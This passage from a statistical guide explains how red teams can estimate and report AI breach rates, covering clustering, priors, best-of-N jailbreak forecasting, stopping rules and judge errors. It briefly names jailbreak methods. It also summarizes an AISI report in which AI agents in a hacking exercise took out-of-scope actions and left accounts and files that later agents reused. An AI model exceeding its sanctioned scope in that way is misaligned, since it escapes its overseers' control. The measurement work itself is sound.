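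A system in public use may face many more attacks than its red team tried. After 300 clean trials, the exact one-sided upper limit is 1%, but the forecast gives a 97% chance of at least one breach in the next 10,000 attacks. The limit bounds the success rate per attack, and a low rate still produces breaches when there are enough attempts.

All these forecasts assume that the new trials come from the same attack process as the old ones. A forecast for repeated attempts on one prompt needs a different model, because prompts can differ in how often they succeed.

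### How much the forecast depends on the prior

With the Jeffreys prior, which favors rates near 0% and 100%, the chance of at least one breach in the next 20 trials drops from 49% to about 29%, and the chance of a breach in the next trial drops from 4.5% to 2.4%.

Winkler and colleagues examined this dependence for the family of Beta(a, a) priors, which includes both. With no events in 20 trials, the 95% posterior upper limit on the event rate is 13.3% under the uniform prior, and it approaches zero as a shrinks. They concluded that such priors are not really noninformative when there are no events. They also objected that these priors all put half their probability on rates above 50%, which few people would believe about a rare event.

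A team can forecast breaches without a prior, but the forecast is less informative. Suppose two tests of 20 trials each, all from the same process, produce five breaches in total. If every order is equally likely, all five fall in the second test only 2.4% of the time. With four breaches in total, all four fall there 5.3% of the time. So after a clean first test, the team can predict at most four breaches in the second with 95% confidence. The 95% guarantee applies to the two tests taken together, whatever the true breach rate.

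Four breaches in 20 would be an observed rate of 20%, well above the 13.9% limit on p. A prediction for the number of breaches has to cover both uncertainty about p and chance variation in the new trials. More trials in the first test reduce the uncertainty about p but not the chance variation in the next 20 attacks.

Winkler and colleagues preferred a prior based on real knowledge. In their main example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an old contrast agent for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the probability of a reaction in the next patient was 0.022%, and there was a 95%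 probability that the risk was below 0.11%.

A red team can do the same if it has evidence from an earlier version of the system. Suppose this evidence supports a Beta(1, 49) prior, which has a mean of 2% and carries as much weight as 50 trials. After 20 clean trials, the chance of at least one breach in the next 20 is 20/89, or 22%.

In the contrast agent example, however, much of the reassurance came from the prior, which already put the risk below 0.75% with 95% probability. The data alone could not rule out a risk of 1.5%. The prior was based on the assumption that the new agent would be about as safe as the old one, but a cautious regulator would want the trial to show this. Winkler and colleagues are right that a planner should use everything known about the system. But a developer's published safety claim should be based on the test results, with any forecast from an informative prior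 reported separately.

### Using an upper limit as an estimate

An upper limit can also mislead when someone uses it in place of p in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem after Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive in a screening program that had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. With that rate and a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, her chance of having the disorder is below 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which raises her chance to 5.3%.

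Here, a high estimate of the false-positive rate made a dangerous condition look less likely, even though a high estimate sounds cautious. A security team would make the same mistake by using an upper limit on a monitor's false-alarm rate to decide whether an alert was real.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining probabilities compounds the pessimism in the rule of three beyond the intended 5% level. Suppose a red team tries ten types of attack 20 times each and sees no breaches. Each type has an exact one-sided limit of 13.9%, so averaging the limits also gives 13.9%. For a limit on the average breach rate across the ten types, the team can instead treat the results as 200 clean trials, which gives 1.5%. This is valid even if the true rates differ, because for a given average, a clean result is most likely when all the rates are equal.

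The same source warns that people who use the rule of three only for zero counts may mix methods when they compare options. If one system has no breaches in 20 trials and another has one, a table might list 15% for the first, from the rule of three, and 5% for the second, from its observed rate. The system with the better result would then look three times worse. The exact one-sided upper limits are 13.9% for the first system and 21.6% for the second.

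## Trials that share a prompt, attacker or scenario

The binomial model assumes that trials are independent, but red teams often try one prompt several times, or give one attacker or scenario many of the trials. A team might run 100 trials by trying each of 10 prompts 10 times. If the target model has refused a prompt nine times, it will probably refuse it a tenth time, so the tenth trial adds little information.

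If the team cares only about these 10 prompts and sees no breaches in 100 trials, the ordinary two-sided upper limit of 3.6% is valid for the prompts' average breach rate. But 10 prompts are a small sample of the wider pool that p describes.

### The design effect

A group of trials that share a prompt, attacker or scenario is a cluster. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how strongly outcomes in the same cluster agree. If each prompt in a pool has its own breach rate, and these rates average p, then

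r = (variance of the breach rates across prompts) / (p(1 − p))

r is 0 when every prompt has the same breach rate, and 1 when some prompts always cause a breach and the rest never do. If one attempt with a prompt causes a breach, the chance that another attempt with the same prompt also does is p + r(1 − p). With p = 5% and r = 0.5, this is 52.5%.

Correlation makes the total count vary more. In a cluster of m trials, each trial contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of breaches. Each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials contributes another r × p(1 − p). The sum is m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r), and the last factor is the design effect:

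design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = n / (design effect)

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give as much information as the actual trials. For 10 prompts with 10 tries each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the effective sample size is 100 / 5.5, or about 18. More tries on the same prompts hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by r, which is 20 in this example.

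Small tests lose just as much information when trials share a prompt. If a team tries four prompts five times each and r is 0.5, the 20 attempts give less information than seven independent trials. If none succeeds, the two-sided 95% upper limit on the breach rate is 42.5%, compared with 16.8% for 20 independent trials.

### A clean test of ten prompts

The table gives confidence limits for 10 prompts, each tried 10 times with no breaches. The limits come from the Clopper-Pearson formula for zero breaches, with the effective sample size as the number of trials.

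| Intraclass correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Two-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 52.6 | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18.2 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30.8% |

These limits are approximate when r is between 0 and 1, because the design effect corrects the variance of the count, not the probability of a clean test. That probability also depends on how breach rates are spread across prompts. For a given p and r, a clean test is most likely when some prompts are immune and the others all have the same breach rate. With r = 0.5, the exact limit is 18.2% in that case and 12.2% if the breach rates follow a beta distribution. The approximate limit is therefore slightly too high even in the least favorable case.

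The larger problem is that the team can't estimate r from a test with no breaches. A hundred refusals from 10 prompts are likely if every prompt has a tiny breach rate, but also if those 10 never work and others in the pool always do. A single breach doesn't help, because the standard estimate of r is then exactly zero, whatever the true value. The team has to take r from earlier tests that produced breaches, or assume a value and report it.

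### Counting one outcome per cluster

A team that doesn't know r can count each prompt once, as breached if any of its tries succeeded. Ten clean prompts then give an upper limit of 31% on the probability that a prompt is breached within 10 tries. The probability of a breach on a single try can't be higher, so 31% is also a valid upper limit on p for any r. This assumes that the prompts are independent, which may be false if one attacker wrote them all.

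When there are breaches, the breach rate per try can differ from the share of prompts breached. If one of ten prompts causes five breaches in 100 tries and the other nine cause none, the observed breach rate is 5% per try, but 10% of prompts were breached. A reported rate needs to be labelled as per try or per prompt.

Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, show how the unit of counting changes a rate. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by AI agents using seven models. AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from one of these runs, so the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

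| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Ten of the 122 runs contained an action, a breach rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Those runs contained 19 actions in total, but 19/122 (15.6%) isn't a breach rate, because one run can contain several actions and the ratio could exceed 100%. Putting 19 and 122 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 10.2% to 23.0%, which excludes the observed rate of 8.2%.

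The pooled 8.2% also describes none of the models well. It depends on how many runs each model received, so it would probably have been higher with more Mythos 5 runs.

Even runs of the same model were not independent. AISI reports that the 19 cases clustered into a few connected behaviors and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. One agent left accounts and files online, and later agents found and reused them. The task prompts in a number of runs also contained the same kind of error, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5, from 11.4% to 35.2%, is therefore probably too narrow, and the published counts are not detailed enough to estimate r and correct the interval.

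### Correcting the interval

Counting each cluster once discards information when r is well below 1. If a test has several breaches, the team can instead estimate the extra variation from the data. Bowyer and colleagues tested one such correction, the clustered standard error, which Evan Miller had recommended for language-model evaluations in 2024. When all clusters have m trials, it can be written as

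clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of (breaches in the cluster − m × k/n)²) / n

Suppose 100 trials, again 10 on each of 10 prompts, produce five breaches. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 4.7 points if all five breaches come from one prompt, and 1.6 points if they come from five different prompts. The 1.6 is smaller than the ordinary standard error only because of chance or an unusually even spread.

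Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered standard errors gives a Wald interval, which still has zero width when a test finds no breaches and can still extend below zero. When all five breaches come from one prompt, it runs from −4.3% to 14.3%.

In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Graubard and Korn (1998) modified the Clopper-Pearson interval for surveys that sample people in clusters. They used it to estimate the prevalence of HIV and cocaine use from national health surveys. In limited simulations, the modified interval had better coverage than intervals based on the normal curve, a logit transformation or the Poisson distribution.

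Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, describes the calculation and a command for it in the statistics program Stata. For the five breaches on one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Divide (k/n)(1 − k/n) by the square of the clustered standard error. This estimates the effective sample size, here 0.0475/0.00225 = 21.1.
2. Reduce it to allow for the small number of clusters, which makes the standard error itself unreliable. The multiplier is the squared ratio of two cutoffs from the t distribution, one for n − 1 degrees of freedom and one for the number of clusters minus the number of strata (separately sampled groups). With 10 prompts in one stratum, these are 99 and 9 degrees of freedom, and the effective sample size falls to 16.2.
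3. Multiply the result by k/n to get an effective number of breaches, here 0.81, and put both numbers into the Clopper-Pearson formulas. The beta distribution accepts fractions, so neither has to be a whole number.

The resulting Korn-Graubard interval runs from 0.06% to 28.2%. Treating the 100 trials as independent would give 1.6% to 11.3%. Other intervals can also use the effective sample size. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval by substituting it for n in the Wilson equation.

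The US National Center for Health Statistics adopted the Korn-Graubard interval in 2017 as part of its rules for publishing proportions. A proportion is too unreliable to publish if the sample size or effective sample size is below 30, or if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide. If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, the proportion also fails when the width is more than 1.3 times the proportion itself. The red-team result above would fail because its effective sample size is too small.

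This method also fails when a test finds no breaches. The first step becomes zero divided by zero, so Ward's command sets the effective sample size equal to n and makes no correction. In one example, none of 376 doctor's visits by a group of younger men involved heart failure, and the command gives an upper limit of 0.98%. For 440 visits by a group of older women, some of which involved heart failure, clustering and unequal survey weights reduced the effective sample size to 119. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be about 3.6%. The agency's rules send such results to a statistician for review, and a red-team test with repeated prompts and no breaches needs the same review.

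### Beta-binomial models

A team can model the differences between prompts directly instead of correcting a binomial interval. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's breach rate is a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and that tries on the same prompt are independent given that rate. The average breach rate is a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). A Bayesian version puts priors on both quantities and calculates a credible interval for the average rate.

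Bowyer and colleagues compared this Bayesian model with other methods on simulated clustered data. They tested Wald, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without an allowance for clustering, and the ordinary Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Only the Bayesian clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. Both the clustered and ordinary Wald intervals failed in small samples.

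The comparison favored the winning Bayesian model because the simulated data came from its own priors, as in the earlier test with independent questions. The clustering was also severe, with a calculated r above 0.59 in half of the simulated cases. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched priors and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than Wald intervals and often did better, though this is a lower standard than 95% coverage.

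They also wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data, but the Korn-Graubard interval is one, and they did not test it. Their results are good evidence against ignoring clusters and against using the clustered Wald interval in small samples, but they don't show that a team must use a Bayesian model.

After a test with no breaches, the Bayesian model still produces an interval, but the prior on clustering largely replaces the missing evidence about r. The team is still assuming a range of values for r, so it needs to report that prior alongside the interval.

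### How many prompts a test needs

A team can avoid much of this problem by choosing more prompts before the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this helps in mathematics and coding evaluations. In GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. The model Qiu tested usually solved either most variants of a template or few of them, and the estimated r was 0.74.

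Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. An interval that treated the problems as independent was about equally wide in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, raised coverage to only 85% with 10 templates. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Its coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with 40 tasks from one, because there was no other repository to resample.

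Qiu therefore estimated r from separate data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With estimates of r from 15 other mathematics questions, coverage for 10 templates rose to 93%. A red team can also estimate r from separate data, but should use it to calculate an effective sample size for the Clopper-Pearson formula. Qiu's interval was based on the normal curve, so it would have zero width after a test with no breaches, and multiplying that width would not change it.

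Borrowed values of r are uncertain. When Qiu used six questions to predict how much concentration would increase the standard deviation, the errors for individual splits of the data mostly ranged from −38% to +20%. With 15 questions, the range was −11% to +16%. The value of r also differs between systems. Among 129 programming systems tested on the same tasks, it mostly lay between 0.007 and 0.073. Results from an earlier version of the same AI system are probably the best guide to r that a red team can get, but a new defense may change r as well as p.

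The team also has to decide which trials belong together. Qiu first split the data by template, then found that templates of different difficulty came from the same original questions, so the data used to estimate r overlapped with the data used to check it. Similarly, if a red team paraphrases one jailbreak twenty times, the paraphrases belong to one cluster even though their wording differs.

At r = 0.74, going from five variants per template to ten doubles the number of trials but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Using the added trials on new templates instead would reduce it by about 29%. For a red team with a fixed number of trials, it is usually best to write more prompts and try each one once. Repeating prompts makes sense when writing new ones takes a lot of time or money, or when the team wants to know what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

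### Repeated attempts on one prompt

The average breach rate per try doesn't determine how often an attacker who can retry a prompt will succeed. If every prompt has a 5% breach rate, the chance that a given prompt succeeds at least once in 10 independent tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If instead 5% of prompts always cause a breach and the rest never do, the average rate per try is still 5%, but only 5% of prompts succeed, no matter how many times each is tried. A test that tries each prompt once can't distinguish these cases.

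The table gives calculated figures for the cases in between, assuming that breach rates average 5% and follow a beta distribution across prompts.

| Intraclass correlation r | Prompts breached within 10 tries | Prompts breached within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 30.0% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A high r makes the team's estimate less precise, but it helps the defender because many prompts keep failing however often someone repeats them. This protection disappears if the attacker can switch prompts. If 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, 10 different prompts drawn at random have a 40% chance of including at least one that works. The right calculation therefore depends on whether the attacker needs an answer to one particular request or would accept any breach.

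### Predicting breach rates at many attempts

Testing every prompt a thousand times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the beta-binomial model to predict the result from fewer tries. Their method, SABER, starts with n tries on each prompt and finds the beta distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. They call its two parameters α and β. For large numbers of tries, the share of prompts still unbreached then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so

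share unbreached after N tries ≈ (share unbreached after n tries) × (n/N)^α

If 30% of prompts are unbreached after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 12% will be unbreached after 1,000. A low α means many prompts have breach rates close to zero, so the unbreached share falls slowly with more tries.

Treating each prompt's observed rate, k/n, as its true rate when calculating its chance of a breach in N tries underestimates the risk, because a prompt with no breaches in 100 tries gets an estimated risk of zero for any N. A prompt with a true rate of 0.3% has a 74% chance of producing no breaches in 100 tries, but only a 5% chance of producing none in 1,000.

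Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for testing jailbreaks, across 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two automated graders. Each method used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests breached within 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the simple method. In one case, SABER predicted 74.3% and the simple method predicted 63.4%, when the true share was 75.2%. SABER's largest error was an underestimate of about 6 points.

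Their data also show that single-try breach rates can mislead someone comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on the first try than one that adds machine-generated text to the prompt, but it had breached more requests after 15 tries.

These are good predictions, but SABER does not make a small test informative, since even 10 tries on each of 159 requests come to 1,590 trials. The average error of 1.66 points is also for the same requests used to fit the model. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to only 40 of the requests and predicted the result for the full set, the average error rose to 2.9 points. Their confidence interval for the prediction accounts for uncertainty in α but not in the share unbreached after n tries, so it omits part of the uncertainty about other requests.

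The method also assumes that each prompt's rate stays constant over a thousand tries, which is reasonable for random changes to a prompt but not for an attacker who learns from refusals. The attack, target, grader and kind of request must also stay the same, since changing any of them can change α.

The choice of a beta distribution matters most for the prompts hardest to breach. It allows breach rates arbitrarily close to zero but not exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every prompt will eventually be breached. Feng and colleagues propose an extension in which a fixed share of prompts is unbreakable, so the share of prompts breached levels off below 100%. But a hundred refusals can't distinguish an unbreakable prompt from one with a breach rate of 0.1%, which would also produce no breaches in 100 tries 90% of the time. After a test with no breaches, the best-fitting model has a breach rate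 of zero for every prompt and predicts no breaches in any number of further tries.

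## Selected attacks, early stopping and scoring errors

Correcting an interval for clustering does not account for how the attacks were chosen, when testing stopped or how the results were scored. Attackers keep whatever works, teams stop once they have shown what they set out to show, and an AI model often does the scoring. Any of these can shift the observed breach rate by more than the difference between the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits.

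### What p means when attackers choose their attacks

An attacker who picks the prompts most likely to succeed will usually get a higher breach rate than one who draws prompts at random. The higher rate is a legitimate estimate of how often this kind of attacker succeeds, but that is a different p from how often this kind of prompt succeeds.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests an attacker might want answered and how often, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. The paper gives two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two true rates. The second, measurement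 validity, is that each observed rate is a sound measurement of its true rate. A confidence interval cannot establish that either condition holds.

Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's language model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for how the model picks words, succeeded on 89% of requests. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a machine-optimized string to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. If each figure came from 100 requests, the Wilson intervals would be 81.4% to 93.7% for Generation Exploitation and 22.8% to 40.6% for GCG, too far apart to attribute the difference to chance.

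Generation Exploitation had 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. GCG had only one response to each request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two success rates don't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings. When one success among 49 responses was enough, the rate rose with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Higher temperatures barely changed the average success rate per try, but they raised many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with 49 tries.

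They also sent 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at high temperature and with no jailbreak. At least one response counted as a breach for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 tries each. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result makes it doubtful that the jailbreak adds much to plain repetition.

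The requests can also fail to match the threat model. The earlier study's authors wrote those 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly violate it, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline. The reported success rates are therefore not rates of policy violations, however narrow their confidence intervals.

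A red team can still use attackers who adapt if it counts each attacker's whole attempt as one trial. For example, it could give each of 20 attackers one goal and one hour, then count how many succeed. Attackers can learn from refusals and stop at their first success, because each attempt still produces a single yes or no. The interval then applies to the rate at which attackers succeed within an hour, which is not directly comparable to a breach rate per prompt.

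### Stopping at the first breach

Stopping causes more trouble when it determines the number of trials. Suppose a team attacks a system until the first breach, at trial n, and reports 1/n as the breach rate. If the true rate is p, the average of these reports is

average of 1/n = p/(1 − p) × ln(1/p)

When the true breach rate is 10%, the average reported rate is 25.6%. Much of the excess comes from the one team in ten that succeeds on its first trial, stops, and reports a breach rate of 100%. These teams alone contribute 10 percentage points to the average.

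The binomial distribution doesn't describe this test, because the number of breaches is fixed at one and the number of trials varies. The geometric distribution gives the probability that the first breach comes at trial n:

P(N = n) = (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p

An interval follows from the same reasoning as Clopper-Pearson. A candidate rate is too low if a breach by trial n would have been very unlikely, and too high if the system would very rarely have lasted that long. The limits solve

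lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)^n = 2.5%

upper limit: (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 2.5%

If testing stops at the first breach and that breach occurs at trial 20, the 95% interval based on the geometric distribution runs from 0.13% to 17.6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one breach in 20 planned trials runs from 0.13% to 24.9%. *Confidence limits based on the first occurrence of an event* (George and Elston, 1993) reported the same pattern for medical data, where the two methods gave equal lower limits but the geometric distribution gave a smaller upper limit.

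The lower limits agree because a first breach by trial 20 is the same event as at least one breach in 20 trials. The upper limits differ because the stopping rule guarantees that the last trial is a breach, so only the 19 failed attacks before it are evidence against a high rate. The upper limit of 17.6% is therefore the Clopper-Pearson limit for no breaches in 19 trials.

When a team stops testing at the first breach, the Clopper-Pearson interval is not designed for this case, but the only harm is that it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% at every low breach rate, whereas with a planned number of trials it drops that far only at certain low rates. At a true rate of 1%, for example, the Wilson lower limit is above the true rate whenever the first breach comes within 17 trials, which happens 15.7% of the time.

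Bayesian credible intervals don't change with the stopping rule. In both designs, the probability of the results is proportional to p(1 − p)^19, so a uniform prior gives an interval of 1.2% to 23.8%. Some statisticians consider this an advantage because the attacker's reason for stopping adds no information about the system. If true rates follow the prior, the interval keeps its 95% coverage on average. But when teams stop at the first breach on a system with a low fixed rate, the calculated coverage of the uniform-prior interval is only about 78%.

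Teams can also test until they reach a set number of breaches greater than one. If a team stops at the third breach and it comes at trial 20, the interval is 3.2% to 33.1%. The lower limit is the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 3 breaches in 20 trials, and the upper limit is the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 2 in 19. The usual unbiased estimate of the breach rate is then 2/19, or 10.5%, instead of 3/20. If a team plans 20 trials, intends to stop early at a breach and never sees one, the ordinary upper limit for zero breaches in 20 trials remains valid, because the probability of 20 trials without a breach is still (1 − p)^20.

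### Adding trials until the interval looks acceptable

Developers who extend a test after a breach raise the chance of a false safety claim, as the example with 299, 473 and 628 trials showed. Auditors can also make a false accusation more likely by stopping as soon as the results indicate a violation. Suppose an auditor computes the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval after every trial and declares a violation once the lower limit exceeds 5%. A system with a true rate of exactly 5% would fail a single planned test less than 2.5% of the time. With a check after every trial, the calculated chance of a false accusation is 4.4% within 20 trials and 8.9% within 100.

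The chance of an error keeps growing because each new trial is another opportunity for the interval to be wrong, and the auditor stops at the first error. With unlimited trials the chance reaches 100%, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that k/n will eventually stray from p by more than any fixed number of standard errors. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) states the practical rule that an analyst can't keep recomputing ordinary intervals, stop when the data prompt it, and then draw conclusions from the last interval.

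A confidence sequence removes this restriction. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Because this guarantee covers all the intervals together, the team can stop at any time and for any reason. The idea goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins.

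*Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets* (2017) gives a version by Robbins that suits breach counts. After k breaches in n trials, the 95% interval contains every rate p for which

(n + 1) × P(X = k) > 0.05

The formula compares how well the count is predicted by a spread of rates and by a single candidate rate p. If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, every count from 0 to n would have probability 1/(n + 1). Dividing this by P(X = k), the count's probability if the rate is p, gives a ratio that starts at 1 and is higher when the spread predicts the count better than p does. If p is the true rate, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the expected next value always equals the current value. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Robbins's interval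 excludes a candidate once its ratio reaches 20, so the chance of ever excluding the true rate is at most 5%.

The table gives the calculated limits for 20 trials.

| Breaches in 20 | Clopper-Pearson, planned test | Robbins confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 26.1% |
| 1 | 0.13% to 24.9% | 0.01% to 34.2% |
| 3 | 3.2% to 37.9% | 1.4% to 47.1% |

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals because they remain valid whenever testing stops. Howard and colleagues found that theirs are less than twice as wide, and that one stays within that limit as the sample grows 100,000-fold.

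For rare breaches, the number of extra trials needed depends on how the formula weights the candidate rates. With equal weights, a team needs 984 clean trials before the upper limit falls to 1%, compared with 368 for a planned two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) replaces the equal weights with a beta distribution and finds that the intervals become more conservative as the weights move away from the true rate. By calculation, a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with a mean of 1%, reduces the 984 trials to 473. The guarantee holds for any weights the team chooses before the first trial, so a poor choice makes the interval wider but not invalid.

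Some published confidence sequences rely on large-sample approximations like those behind the Wald interval, so red teams with few breaches should avoid them. A team that expects to look at its results only two or three times can do without a confidence sequence by fixing those looks in advance and dividing the 5% error allowance among them.

### Reporting the worst of ten attack types

Choosing which results to report has much the same effect as choosing when to stop. Suppose a team tests ten attack types with 20 trials each, and the true rate is 5% for all of them. Any one type has a 7.5% chance of showing three or more breaches. The chance that at least one of the ten does is

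1 − (1 − 0.075)^10 ≈ 54%

Suppose a team makes 20 independent attempts with each of ten attack types, all with a true breach rate of 5%, and publishes only the result for the type with the most breaches. Three breaches in 20 give a 95% Wilson interval of 5.2% to 36.0%, which excludes the true rate. At least one type reaches three breaches more than half the time, so the published Wilson interval misses the true rate that often. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval excludes 5% only after four or more breaches, which happens for at least one type in 14.8% of such tests. The observed rate for the worst type averages 13.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

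The Bonferroni correction addresses this by splitting the 5% error allowance equally among the ten intervals, as with the ten upper limits earlier, so each interval needs 99.5% confidence. The overall 95% confidence then applies to all ten intervals together, including the one for the worst result, even if the attack types aren't independent.

For three breaches in 20, the correction widens the Clopper-Pearson interval from 3.2%–37.9% to 1.4%–47.6%. It also makes real weaknesses harder to detect, because it raises the number of breaches needed to put the lower limit above 5% from four to six. If an attack type has a true breach rate of 20%, the chance of detecting that its rate is above 5% drops from 58.9% to 19.6%.

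The correction must count every attack type the team tried, including those it left out of the report. Someone who reads about one successful attack can't make this correction without knowing how many others the team tested.

Fresh trials are often a better use of effort. The team can use the 200 trials to find the worst attack type, then run it again on new prompts. An ordinary interval from the new trials alone needs no correction, because the luck that singled out this type doesn't affect them. If the true rate is 5% for every type, the new trials will show 5% on average instead of 13.4%. Similarly, if an attacker has tuned a prompt template on a set of requests, the team needs new requests to measure how well the template works.

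### Correcting for a judge's errors

So far, a breach has meant a real failure of the system, but a team only sees what its judge flags. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another AI model. Its sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. The expected flagged rate is

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

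Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which warned that the share of positive medical tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is:

p ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity flags 5 of 100 replies. Corrected for the judge's errors, the estimated breach rate is (0.05 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.01/0.86, or about 1.2%. At that rate, about one of the five flags is expected to be correct and four false. When breaches are rare, even a small false-flag rate can produce most of the apparent breaches because it applies to so many harmless replies.

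If the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, it can put the ordinary confidence limits through the same formula. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 in 100 runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The correction makes the lower limit negative, so it is set to zero, and lowers the upper limit to 8.5%. The corrected results are therefore consistent with a system that never fails, even though the uncorrected interval appears to prove that the system can be breached.

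The estimate itself can also be negative, and would be −1.2% with three flags instead of five. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens when no true rate could produce the observed share under the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Chance may explain an observed share slightly below the assumed false-positive rate, but a large shortfall suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong. For example, if a judge really flags 4% of harmless replies, it would flag none of 100 replies at most 1.7% of the time.

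The correction fails when a judge flags breaches and harmless replies equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the flags contain no information about p. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can become much wider as the denominator approaches zero. With 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity, the denominator is 0.1, so a chance change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by ten points.

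### Missed breaches after a clean test

When a judge flags nothing, its sensitivity is the main concern. The flagged rate is at least sensitivity × p, where p is the true breach rate, so dividing the upper limit on the flagged rate by the sensitivity gives a valid upper limit on p, whatever the specificity. The table shows the one-sided 95% limits.

| Sensitivity of the judge | No flags in 20 trials | No flags in 300 trials |
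|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 27.8% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 69.6% | 5.0% |

A judge that misses half the breaches therefore makes 300 clean trials worth about as much as 150 with a perfect judge.

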